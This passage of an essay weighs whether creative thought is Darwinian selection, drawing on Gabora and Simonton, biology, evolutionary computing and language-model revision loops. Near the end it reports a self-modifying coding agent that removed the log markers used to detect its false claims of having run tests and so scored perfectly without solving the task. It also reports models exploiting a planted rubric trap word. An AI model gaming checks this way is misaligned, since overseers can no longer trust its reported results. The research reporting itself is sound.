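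Simonton had also pointed out that artists and scientists do not have to rely on memory, because they have sketchbooks and notebooks. He asked whether Gabora would accept that creativity is Darwinian at least in those cases. She would not, and gave the example of a designer who is stuck on a chair for relaxing in. He goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. When he looks at his drawing again the next day, he realises that if a small beanbag fits the shape of a hand, a big one could fit the shape of a body. His idea of the design has changed even though the drawing is the same.

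The two returned to the subject in 2015, after Simonton published a study of Thomas Edison's career. Gabora (2015), in *Probing the mind behind the (literal and figurative) lightbulb*, argued that creators can set an output aside but cannot go back to how they understood the task before making it. Simonton (2015) discussed backtracking again in his reply, *So We Meet Again!*. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, he still counts it as a sign that BVSR is at work.

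Gabora's position here is in tension with her point about reviving dead ideas. If a creator who returns to an old sketch always has a new thought about it, then the return produces a new candidate, as normally happens in evolution, rather than reviving the old idea.

The two sides are also largely discussing different moments. Gabora is right that Picasso probably had a different conception of the painting each time he made and first judged a sketch. But Simonton's reply concerns a later comparison, when Picasso can lay the sketches side by side and judge them all by whatever criteria he has that day, even if he used different ones while making them.

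Gabora's own example supports Simonton. In 2005 she accepted that selection may be relevant when an artist chooses which paintings to show at a gallery. The artist made those paintings one after another too, and each may have changed what the artist wanted from the next. If that history does not rule out selection for the gallery, a similar history should not rule out selection from a pile of sketches. Gabora could reply that the paintings are separate finished works while the sketches express one unfinished idea, but she would then be relying on honing rather than on the change in criteria.

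Simonton's reply covers only the choice among sketches that already exist. It does not explain how Picasso came to draw the last one. If he learned from each sketch, that learning may account for most of the improvement.

### How much change is too much?

In her 2011 paper, Gabora states the key premise in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, she grants that selection criteria are "always changing", so even in biology the assumption of equal criteria is only approximately true. She considers the assumption especially risky when the first candidate affects the criteria for the second. In the strong form, a Darwinian account fails if producing the first idea "in any way changed the criteria" for the second, or if the second could not have taken the form it did without the first.

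The strong version excludes too much. Each essay a teacher reads slightly influences how they mark the next, so by this rule a teacher marking thirty essays could never select the best. Organisms would also fail the test. A tree that shades the ground changes which seedlings do well there, and Campbell accepted that every mutation alters its own conditions of selection to some degree. The requirement about form has a similar problem. An oak seedling could not exist without its parent, yet the two may compete for the same light and water.

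Elsewhere, in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change*, Gabora notes that bacteria exchange genes so freely that three *Escherichia coli* genomes shared fewer than 40% of their genes. This exchange blurs the lines of descent that natural selection normally works along, but she still considers natural selection a reasonable approximation in biology, because such exchange is much less common there than in culture. If biology can depart from the ideal in this way and still count as selection, small changes in criteria should not disqualify creative thought.

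Gabora's conclusion is also stronger than her premise supports. If each idea *can* alter the criteria for the next, then two successive ideas may be judged by different criteria, but she concludes that no two ideas are ever judged by the same ones. She would need to show that the criteria change every time, and by enough to matter.

A change in criteria matters if it reverses the order of the candidates. Suppose sketch A scores 8 and sketch B scores 5 by Monday's standard, and they score 7 and 6 by Tuesday's. A wins by either standard, so it makes no difference that Picasso judged A on Monday and B on Tuesday. If they score 4 and 6 by Tuesday's standard instead, A wins by Monday's standard and B by Tuesday's. This is close to Brandon's test for a common environment, which is whether the competing types keep the same order of fitness from place to place. The defensible version of Gabora's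 claim is therefore that the more often a new idea would change the ranking of the others, the less sense it makes to treat them as members of one generation. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in creative work.

A strong reversal would still leave open whether the argument rules out selection or only generations. One reason to think that selection needs generations comes from the philosopher Samir Okasha, whom Gabora cites in her 2007 commentary. In *Which processes are selection processes?*, Okasha (2001) discussed an attempt to describe operant conditioning in Darwinian terms, and pointed out that whether a sequence of responses seems to evolve depends on how many responses one groups together. Suppose a rat presses a lever in 2 of its first 10 responses and 8 of the next 10. In groups of ten, lever-pressing rises from 20% to 80%, but in a single group of twenty, half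 the responses are presses and there is no change to explain. This problem arises even if the criteria are constant. It is most serious for short sequences, because a trend in a long one will usually show up whether one counts in tens or in fifties.

Selection in the focused sense requires less than this. Gabora considers a thinker who produces one variant at a time and keeps or discards it, and says that calling this selection is an "idiosyncratic use of the term 'selection'". She adds that a thinker who returned to the same state after each rejection would keep having the same thought. That is true only if a given state of mind always leads to the same next thought, and a thinker who remembers the rejection avoids the loop anyway.

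Suppose a novelist finishes a second draft and compares it with the first. Writing the second draft has changed what the novelist wants from the book, but both drafts are now judged by the new standard, and the novelist keeps one because of what it contains. This is selection between two candidates, and it does not require a series of generations. Gabora says that selection between only two ideas would be "incredibly inefficient", which is a fair criticism of how much it can achieve, but it is still selection.

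The changing standard causes a bigger problem when the novelist repeats the process. Suppose the second draft is better than the first by the spring standard, and a third draft is better than the second by the summer standard. Each comparison was fair by the standard used at the time, but the first draft might be better than the third by the summer standard. The novelist will not find out if they threw the first draft away in the spring.

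## The case from biology: organisms change what they are selected for

Biologists have known since Darwin that organisms change the conditions they live under, and so change which traits help them survive and reproduce. They generally still call the process natural selection. If they are right, a novelist's drafting could still be a form of selection even when one draft changes what the novelist wants from the next.

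### Frequency dependence and niche construction

A type can change its own prospects by becoming common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, and the balance of the sexes is a standard example. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, summarises the usual explanation for why species with separate sexes tend to have equal numbers of each. Suppose a population has 20 males and 80 females, and each female has two young. The 20 males father all 160 young, an average of eight each. Parents who tend to produce sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread. As males become more common, the advantage of having sons shrinks, and it disappears when the numbers are equal. If males came to outnumber females, parents would do better to have daughters.

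Organisms also change their physical surroundings. Darwin's 1881 book on earthworms describes how they are adapted to an environment they have shaped themselves. Biologists now call this niche construction, where a niche is the sum of the selection pressures on a population. Fromhage and Houston (2022) discuss beaver dams in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*. If people filled the landscape with dams and lakes, beavers would benefit little from building more, and selection would probably act against their ability to build dams if it had any disadvantage. Criteria in a rubric similarly lose their effect when they are saturated.

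In 1983 Lewontin expressed the idea in two pairs of equations. The first pair was his description of standard evolutionary theory:

d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*E*)

*O* stands for the organisms and *E* for their environment, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which they change. The organisms evolve in a way that depends on both, while the environment changes by itself, as a climate might. Lewontin's alternative alters only the second equation:

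d*O*/d*t* = *f*(*O*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *g*(*O*, *E*)

In the second pair, *O* and *E* each affect how the other changes. Fromhage and Houston think the first pair was unfair to earlier biologists, who had not overlooked the influence of organisms on their environment. But if *O* is the draft and *E* is the writer's criteria, the second pair compactly expresses Gabora's premise that each idea can alter the criteria for the next. Since *f* could be any rule of change, the equations fit honing as well as selection.

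Fromhage and Houston also point out that the two halves of the second pair are less alike than they look. Natural selection favours traits that suit organisms to their environment, but it does not make the environment suit the organisms. As the biologist George Williams put it, "organisms adapt to their environment, never vice versa".

In creative work, unlike in biology, someone can change the selection criteria to suit a favourite candidate. For example, a playwright who likes a dark opening scene can turn a comedy into a tragedy, so that the scene fits the play better without being rewritten. The biological cases show that selection can continue while organisms alter their environment, but they are little help in understanding what happens when someone changes the criteria for this reason.

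### The Price equation

The argument that selection needs only a difference in success at each step is easiest to state with an equation that the population geneticist George Price introduced in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). It divides the change in a set of candidates into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the full version:

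*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

- *z* is any trait one can measure, such as the quality of a draft. *z̄* is its average, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average from one set to the next.
- *w* is a candidate's fitness, meaning how much it contributes to the next set, and *w̄* is the average fitness.
- Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance, is the average of *w* times *z*, minus *w̄* times *z̄*. It is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to contribute more. This is the selection term.
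- E(*w* Δ*z*) is the average change between candidates and their descendants, weighted by fitness. It includes mutation, learning and revision.

The poet in the earlier example writes ten drafts of average quality 5, keeps the best five, which average 6, and revises them until they average 9. Fitness is 1 for each draft the poet keeps and 0 for the others, so *w̄* is 0.5. The covariance is 3 − 2.5, or 0.5. Half of the drafts gain an average of three points, so the second term is 1.5. Dividing both terms by *w̄* gives 1 point for selection and 3 for revision, which add up to the rise from 5 to 9.

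The division is partly a matter of convention. Frank describes another version, in which the second term averages the change over all the candidates, including those that leave no descendants. Suppose revision would have added only one point to each of the poet's rejected drafts. The average gain from revision is then two points, and the other two points count as selection. Frank sees uses for both versions. Gabora's claim that acquired changes swamp the effects of selection therefore depends partly on which version one uses.

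The equation does not explain where the fitness values come from. A biologist can assume the values and calculate the result, or observe both sets and infer the values. In Brandon's example of plants on contaminated soil, the covariance is not zero, because one genotype left more descendants. The calculation is the same whether the cause was in the plants or in the soil.

Price's own definition of selection, published posthumously in *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), is stricter because it requires the amounts passed on to be "non-randomly related" to the trait. He meant it to cover natural selection, trial-and-error learning and choosing a book from a shelf. He even applied it to Mussorgsky's *Pictures at an Exhibition*, with the pictures on show as the first set and the music as the second, measured by the number of bars Mussorgsky wrote for each picture. The definition compares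 one set with the next and places no condition on what happens to the criteria afterwards.

The equation also cannot predict the next step without new information. Even if we know that the poet's drafts now average 9, we don't know which of them the poet will keep tomorrow. Critics have called the equation a tautology, and some compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, and said so in 1995, but he thinks some mathematical identities are useful because they reveal connections. Since the equation holds for any set with descendants, its fit to creative thought is not evidence that creative thought works by selection.

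### A second round with the thirty ideas

In Gabora and Kauffman's example, the thinker was left with 15 ideas of type A, 5 of type B and 10 of type C. Suppose the criteria then change to disfavour A and favour B, so that on average each A idea leaves 2/3 of an offspring, each B idea 2 and each C idea 1.

| Type | At the start | After round 1 | Offspring per idea in round 2 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
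| A | 10 | 15 | 2/3 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

To apply the Price equation, let *z* be 1 for an A idea and 0 for any other, so that *z̄* is A's share. The selection term is +1/6 in the first round and −1/6 in the second, so A's share rises from a third to a half and then falls back to a third. Selection took place in both rounds, because the ideas' traits affected how many offspring they left, but the final proportions are the same as at the start.

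One might object that changes that cancel out should not count as selection. Brandon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two such cases. In the first, birds in a polluted wood eat more of the pale moths, so dark adults survive twice as well as pale adults, but pale larvae survive twice as well as dark larvae. Neither type ends up with more offspring. Brandon denies that this is natural selection, because fitness belongs to the whole life cycle. In the second case, an organism can breed only if it inherits two different versions of a gene. Half of each generation dies without breeding, and the survivors' young are born in the same proportions as before. Brandon counts this as selection in every generation, even though it produces no lasting change.

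The thirty ideas are closer to the second case because they leave offspring in each round. The moths would be the better comparison if the thinker had reviewed the same ideas twice before developing any of them.

Cumulative adaptation requires both selection and improvements that build on earlier ones. Arthur illustrates this with a lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters and opens on a line from *Hamlet*. Someone who spun all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, the lock would open in about ten minutes. But if the target phrase changed completely after every spin, a letter kept from an earlier spin would be right only by chance, and correct letters would not accumulate.

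Selection on its own can only sort what already exists, but accumulation also helps explain how it contributes to new things. As *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains, an eye needs many mutations. If an organism with most of them leaves many descendants, there are more places for the next useful mutation to occur. The thirty ideas could benefit slightly from this effect. While there were 15 A ideas instead of 10, the thinker had more chances to come up with a new variant of A, and a variant good enough to survive the change of criteria would be a lasting gain. The example's numbers do not include any such gain.

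Some improvements can last even when conditions change. Fromhage and Houston note that sharp eyesight and fast reflexes may help a predator even as the temperature changes. In the same way, clear dialogue helps a play whether it is a comedy or a tragedy, so a playwright's dialogue could improve steadily while the plot goes back and forth.

Fromhage and Houston argue that cumulative improvement needs a criterion that lasts while species and environments change. They propose the number of offspring an individual has, weighted by each offspring's expected contribution to the future gene pool. A dam may change which traits are useful to a beaver, but traits still spread by contributing to later generations. A writer who changes their mind about the purpose of a book may have no such lasting criterion, unless someone else supplies one.

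### Common at one time or across time

Brandon's definition requires a common selective environment. How far this supports Gabora depends on whether rivals must share the environment at one time or the environment must stay the same over time.

Brandon does not separate these questions, but his examples suggest an answer. The plants on clean and contaminated soil grow in the same season, and the problem is that they face different conditions. So for one round of selection, it is enough that the rivals share an environment during that round. Brandon also says that adaptive evolution, in which one type keeps increasing at the expense of others, requires the types to keep the same order of fitness. This requirement concerns what selection achieves over many rounds. The thirty ideas in the example all face the same tests within each round, so both rounds qualify as selection. But the order of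 fitness reverses between rounds, so the gains do not last.

The definition does support Gabora when a novelist judges each draft only once, by the standard they hold that day. The verdicts may then differ only because the standard changed, as with the teacher who marked two essays by different criteria. Brandon would not count a choice based on such verdicts as selection.

Biologists avoid this problem with what they call a common garden experiment, in which they grow the competing types under the same conditions. A novelist can do much the same by rereading both drafts on the same day. Brandon's condition therefore rules out treating a series of separate verdicts as selection, but it does not rule out selection among drafts written one after another.

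### One idea that is never copied

Sometimes a thinker keeps changing a single idea, so there is no second draft to compare it with. Philosophers of biology disagree about a similar case, in which a single living thing persists and changes without reproducing. Frédéric Bouchard's example is the quaking aspen, which can grow into a grove of many trunks on one root system and live for thousands of years. Papale (2021) explains in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* that Bouchard regards reproduction as only one way to succeed in evolution, and persistence as another.

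The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle extends this reasoning to the whole biosphere. According to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, life on Earth helps keep the planet habitable. Most Darwinians rejected the idea that the biosphere evolved to do this, because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) argues that the hypothesis would make sense if Lewontin's conditions were extended to cover differences in persistence.

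Godfrey-Smith has called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Papale objects that things which merely persist will probably die out before they accumulate many useful changes, so persistence alone cannot easily explain new traits. Brandon argues that complex adaptations require development to start over in each generation. A mutation in an aspen's root runner affects only some of the cells in the next trunk, so it cannot fundamentally change how the tree grows. These objections are weaker for ideas, because a writer can work on one manuscript for decades and can start it again from the first page.

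Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that selection can work through persistence alone in a population of things that differ, but deny that it can work on a single thing. They rely on Lewontin's distinction between variational and transformational explanations. An anthology may be good because the editor turned down the weak poems. This is a variational explanation, because it explains why the anthology contains these poems and not others. The anthology may instead be good because every poet revised their poem. This is a transformational explanation, because it explains how each poem changed. Hermida and Okasha consider only variational explanations Darwinian.

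On this view, someone who reworks one idea without rejecting any alternative is not selecting. The Price equation gives the same result. A set with one member has no variation, so the covariance is zero and the second term accounts for all the change.

Selection can still happen within the idea. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* (2025) accepts that a single Gaia cannot evolve by selection at its own level, and considers instead selection among the parts of the system. Similarly, a poet who tries forty adjectives in one line is selecting among parts of a poem, even if there is only ever one poem.

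Arthur goes further and argues that the features of a single thing can undergo cumulative selection if they vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and the variation is slow enough to preserve earlier gains. The lock is an example, since opening it does not require a second lock. Arthur is happy for biologists to reserve the word "evolution" for populations that reproduce, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

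Even Arthur's broad account leaves out much deliberate revision. He points out that people do not learn French by talking gibberish to French speakers until someone replies. A writer who cuts a repeated paragraph after reading a critique is not varying the text randomly either. Arthur does include the training of neural networks, because each update uses a random sample of the data. But the update follows a direction calculated to reduce the error on that sample, so it is more like the locksmith filing a key than someone spinning the wheels of a lock.

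It is also hard to tell selection from luck in a single case. Hermida and Okasha compare this to tossing a biased coin once and getting heads. The bias made heads more likely, but it is impossible to tell from one toss whether the result was due to the bias or to chance. With written work, it is sometimes possible to repeat the judgement, for example by showing many editors a draft with and without a particular change and counting how many prefer each version. A thinker working alone cannot do this as easily, because they will remember their first decision.

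## The case from evolutionary computing: search without a fixed fitness function

Programmers can build a search whose selection criteria change while it runs, and examine what it finds. They generally still call this evolutionary search. Their experiments help show which assumptions of the generational algorithm a search can do without, and what it loses without them.

### Replacing one candidate at a time

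The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) strategy, has one parent and one child. It copies the parent with a random change, keeps whichever of the two scores higher, and repeats. If it were searching for the number with the largest square, it would replace a parent of 18 with a child of 26, and would keep the 26 if the next child were 10. A novelist who rereads two drafts, keeps the better one and revises it does much the same.

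A steady-state algorithm has a larger population but also replaces one member at a time. A newcomer may compete with one candidate that is a single step old and another that has survived a thousand steps, so there are no distinct generations. Engineers still treat both methods as ordinary evolutionary algorithms, because each comparison needs only two candidates and one standard.

Both methods normally keep the fitness function fixed, which guarantees that the (1+1) strategy's current candidate never gets worse. A fixed function also lets the program store a score instead of recalculating it. If the function changes, the stored score is out of date. Suppose the program has stored a score of 676 for the number 26, then switches to scoring each number by the square of its distance from 31. The number 10 now scores 441 and 26 would score only 25, so 10 should replace 26. But a program that compares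 441 with the stored 676 will keep 26.

The remedy is to score the old candidates again before each comparison. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that does this. In two of its experiments, 100 parents produce 200 offspring in each generation, and the program scores all 300 by the current standard before keeping the best 100. Rescoring makes each comparison fair, but it does not restore the guarantee, because replacing 26 with 10 is still a loss by the old rule even though it is an improvement by the new one.

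### Tests that evolve

In coevolution, a candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also evolving. In an early and influential example, *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) looked for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For 16 items, the best human design used 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 in 1969.

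Hillis first evolved 65,536 networks at a time against a sample of test sequences, and the best network he found needed 65 comparisons. The populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. Also, after the first few generations, almost all the viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. Rubric criteria that every answer meets likewise don't help to rank the answers.

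He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test sequences, and it scored a point for every sequence that the network at its location failed to sort. When a flawed type of network became common, tests that exposed the flaw spread, and that type lost its advantage. The best network from these runs needed 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Hillis called the results preliminary, but he saw no sign of the populations getting stuck even after tens of thousands of generations.

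The search did better than it had with fixed criteria, even though none of the four assumptions of the generational algorithm held. The tests changed over time, the networks influenced them, networks at different locations faced different tests, and a score from one generation meant little in another.

However, Hillis never changed what counted as sorting. A network that can sort every sequence of 16 zeros and ones can sort any 16 numbers, so 65,536 tests are enough to check it completely. The parasites only changed which of those tests a network had to face. The playwright who turns a comedy into a tragedy comes closer to changing what counts as success.

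### How coevolution fails

Coevolution can fail when it has no external measure of progress. In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Watson and Pollack (2001) distinguish a player's perceived performance, which depends on its opponents, from its performance on an external measure. They found that this difference, combined with multidimensional strategies, can be enough to cause oscillation and failure.

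Cycling is easy to produce. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and two players compete on whichever number they are closer on, with the higher number winning. Player A is (2, 9), B is (6, 8) and C is (3, 6). B beats C on the second number, A beats B on the second, and C beats A on the first. In a population of C players, B will spread, then A will replace B, and C will replace A. Each newcomer beats the players it replaces, but if the external measure is the sum of the two numbers, the population goes from 9 to 14, then to 11, and back to 9.

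A second failure, disengagement, happens when one side gets too far ahead. Suppose each player is a single number and the larger number wins. If one side's numbers run from 50 to 60 and the other's from 10 to 20, the first side wins every match. A 20 is better than a 10, but both score zero. Selection then has no differences to act on, and both sides drift. The same would happen to sorting networks if the tests became so hard that every network failed all of them. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the parasites less virulent, and its results with sorting networks suggest this can help.

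Both sides can also settle at a mediocre level. For example, two tennis clubs might play only each other, with all their members staying at the back of the court. A skilled volleyer would beat any of them, but a player who is just learning to volley loses more points than before and drops down the rankings. Neither club improves, and because each wins about half its matches, the members can't tell from the results that anything is wrong. *Coevolutionary Statics*, a slide from a workshop talk, attributes such stable states to a "lack of objective information".

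Archives of past opponents are a common defence, particularly against cycling. Suppose the program keeps A, B and C in an archive and makes every newcomer play all three. C can no longer spread just because A is common, since C still loses to B. A player such as (7, 11), which is higher than all three on both numbers, beats them all and can take over. The standard still changes as the archive grows, but newcomers must still play the earlier opponents.

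Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019) describes a related approach in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Early agents played very well on average, but the developers could always train another agent to exploit their weaknesses. DeepMind therefore evolved a population of agents with varied strategies and used five different agents in its matches against professionals.

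An archive helps less with the other two failures. If the old opponents all stay at the back of the court, the beginning volleyer gets no extra credit against them, and if they lose to everyone, matches against them can't distinguish a 50 from a 60.

### Novelty search

Novelty search rewards candidates for differing from what came before. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define a candidate's novelty as its average distance from its nearest neighbours:

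*ρ*(*x*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

The neighbours are the *k* candidates that behave most like *x*, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. Each *d* is the distance from *x* to one of them. The program adds a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a set threshold.

Suppose that robots move along a corridor, and earlier ones stopped at 2, 3 and 10 metres. With *k* = 2, a new robot that stops at 7 metres is 3 and 4 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 3.5 and it enters the archive. The next robot stops at 7.5 metres and scores 1.5, because its nearest neighbours are now 0.5 and 2.5 metres away. If it had come before the robot at 7 metres, it would have scored 3.5.

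This is the closest engineered case to Gabora's premise that each idea can change the criteria for the next, although the formula stays the same. The instruction is always "Be unlike anything so far", but what satisfies it depends on what the search has already found. The same is true for a poet who wants above all to be original, whereas the playwright, who no longer wants a comedy, has changed the goal itself.

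*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* notes that the same individual has different fitness values in different generations. It argues that a landscape of peaks and valleys still describes a single generation well, but not the whole run. In practice, the search is therefore a series of ordinary selections, each by a slightly different standard.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in mazes. One version of the program rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, another rewarded them for finishing somewhere new, and a third gave them random scores. The numbers of runs that produced a robot able to reach the exit were:

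| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, some dead ends are close to the exit. A fixed goal of getting close to the exit keeps robots in them, because the way out first leads further from the exit. Novelty search stops rewarding a dead end once enough robots have been there. But when two outer walls were removed, robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside, and novelty search did not do statistically significantly better than the fixed goal. Much of its success in the hard maze thus depended on immovable walls that limited where the robots could go.

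The results also depended on how the designers described behaviour. Lehman and Stanley usually recorded where each robot stopped. When they recorded only its distance from the exit, robots in different places could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs.

According to *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random sampling of behaviours. In a maze, this means a robot becomes about equally likely to stop anywhere it can reach. Choosing control programs at random would not produce this result, because many programs may lead to the same spot and very few to another. Novelty search offers coverage rather than improvement. Covering a small maze includes finding the exit, but *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017) warns that in a large space of behaviours the search can spend most of its effort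 in regions that will never lead to anything promising.

Novelty search does improve one trait, the ability to produce varied offspring. Doncieux and colleagues found that it favours parents whose offspring behave in many different ways, and that it keeps doing so long after the search has reached the limits of the space. This ability is useful wherever the gaps are, so a changing standard can still produce cumulative change in traits that help candidates keep up with it.

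The archive matters because it records where the search has been. *BR-NS* (2021) reports that, in earlier studies, searches that measured novelty against the current population alone were less reliable and explored the space less evenly.

### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. It showed a user 15 images, the user picked one or more, and the program produced a new set by randomly altering the small networks behind the chosen images. In 2007 its co-creator, the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley, was breeding an alien face when the eyes moved lower and began to look like wheels. According to Quanta Magazine, he went along with the change and ended up with a sports car. He doubted he would have got one by trying to breed a car from the start.

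This process has the full cycle that Gabora and Kauffman looked for in creative thought and did not find. The user compares 15 images on one screen and chooses one, the chosen image has varied offspring, and the user then chooses among those. The user's standard may change from one screen to the next, as Stanley's did, but the images on each screen compete for the same person's attention at the same time.

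Users could also continue from any image that someone else had published, however old. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) counted more than 7,500 images published by August 2010, 88% of which branched from another image. The average image had about 151 generations behind it, although a single session averaged only 20. Top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, against 0.09 for images overall, so a high rating was some guide to how an image's children would be rated. Yet most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents, so a program that kept only the current favourites would have discarded the parents of most later ones.

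Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again, using each image as a fixed target. They used the same type of network and the same evolutionary algorithm, but a program scored each candidate by how closely its pixels matched the target. Each run had a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations. Out of 20 runs per image, 14 reproduced a very simple pattern, 11 a crescent and 1 an eye. None reproduced a warped pattern, a butterfly or a skull. On Picbreeder, the skull had taken 74 generations and the eye 12. The one successful run for the eye took 4,840.

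This is because the ancestors of these images did not look like them. The skull's ancestors included a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which users had liked for their own sake. A program that rewards resemblance to a skull will reject a doughnut, and Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would only make that rejection more certain.

The comparison is less even than it looks, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. Picbreeder's users came across the skull once, among thousands of other images, and Woolley and Stanley accept that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. Free exploration was good at finding something interesting, which is easier than finding a particular skull. The runs also replaced human judgement with a pixel comparison, so the fixed target was not the only difference.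 The experiment strongly supports the narrower point that a standard can describe the finished work well and still be a poor guide to the steps that lead to it. Simonton's final utility has this weakness as an account of how creators choose.

Removing the target does not ensure variety either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, and gave it no goal. In its default form, the model published dozens of slight variations on the same shapes. Its archives scored 0.614 on a measure of visual variety, compared with 0.612 for entirely random choices and 0.681 for the human archive. Letting the model see its last ten steps lowered the score to 0.512. The project's website, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, replays one such run, in which the top-rated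 list filled up with soda-can lids that the model had each rated 5 out of 5.

Instructing the model to adopt 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but 10–20% of the images were then noisy patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues describe the model as having a "clear favorite" even among very diverse images. A judge with such steady preferences works much like an implicit fixed fitness function. Picbreeder's selection criteria probably kept changing in part because hundreds of people with different tastes took turns.

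### When the problem evolves with the solution

Designers often revise their initial requirements as they work. In 1996 the design researchers Mary Lou Maher and Josiah Poon proposed a model of this process as coevolution between problems and solutions. The current requirements serve as the fitness function for designs, the resulting designs then serve as the fitness function for requirements, and the cycle repeats. For example, a family may ask an architect for a bigger kitchen, then see a sketch with a table by the garden door and realise they mainly want somewhere to eat together. A cheaper plan that leaves the kitchen alone may be the best under the new requirement.

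Hillis's tests spread by exposing faults in the networks, whereas in Maher and Poon's model a requirement can score well because it suits the current designs. This is realistic, but it also lets a designer keep a weak design by lowering the requirements. A client, a budget or a building code can limit how far the designer lowers them.

POET, a program that Stanley and colleagues at Uber released in 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with the two-legged robots that cross them. Quanta Magazine describes a robot that learned to cross flat ground while dragging one knee. The program moved it to a course with tree stumps, where it had to learn to walk upright. When it returned to the flat course, it finished much faster than before, a comparison that was possible because the course had not changed.

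In evolutionary coding agents, a language model writes the new variants. The best-known systems keep the selection criteria fixed. Users of AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, supply a program that scores every candidate. Language models propose changes to the code, and a database keeps good earlier versions as starting points for new ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. Because the scoring program stays the same, early and late versions can be compared without retesting.

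The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Its developers graded it on fixed sets of programming tasks, and its success rate on one of them, SWE-bench, rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, they tried to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had run tests, and used markers in its logs to detect such reports. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. It had changed the evidence that the scoring rule relied on, while the rule itself stayed the same.

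Digital Red Queen (2026) is designed to change the standard every round. A language model evolves programs that fight for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War, and each round's program has to beat a growing archive of the winners of all earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the programs got better at beating human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution, and programs from separate runs came to behave more alike.

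## Are rival answers still graded by the same rubric?

Gabora argues that successive ideas are not rivals, because each is judged by a different standard. Whether that is true of a language model's answers depends on when the rubric changes. It can change between drafts, between training steps, after the model has written a group of answers but before it learns from them, or between rounds of training.

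### Inside a revision chain

Self-Refine, a method from 2023, has a language model criticise its own draft and then rewrite it. The model might draft "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, criticise it as rude, and write a politer version. If the process repeats, the next critique may concern a different fault, such as vagueness. The faults that count can therefore differ from draft to draft, even if the instructions stay the same.

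In specification self-correction, the model also rewrites the rubric. Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, tested this on rubrics with deliberate flaws. In one example, the task was to review the film *Zootopia* with a focus on its photography, and the rubric called for extravagantly ornate prose. Gallego had added a few lines of code that gave the maximum score to any text containing the word "exorbitant". One cycle has four steps:

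1. The model writes a review that aims for the highest score. It mentions the "exorbitant fertility of a baroque garden".
2. The model explains its review by criticising it with the rubric.
3. The model writes a new version of the rubric for other language models to use. The prompt does not mention any flaw. The new version still asks for ornate prose, but the code is gone.
4. The model does the original task again, this time with the new rubric.

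Across five models, the trap word appeared in an average of 59% of first answers and 3.2% of final ones. Simply telling the models not to game the rubric left the rate at about 42%. Gallego also planted instructions in the configuration files of two coding agents, such as one to end every text with a question. The agents followed them in 69% of first attempts and none of the final ones, though each agent did only eight tasks.

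Gabora's premises hold most fully in a cycle where the model writes one answer at a time and its first answer leads to a change in the rubric for the second. In this cycle, the model never scores the first answer by the new rubric or the second by the old one, and it delivers the second without comparing the two. This is not selection in the focused sense, even if the second answer is much better.

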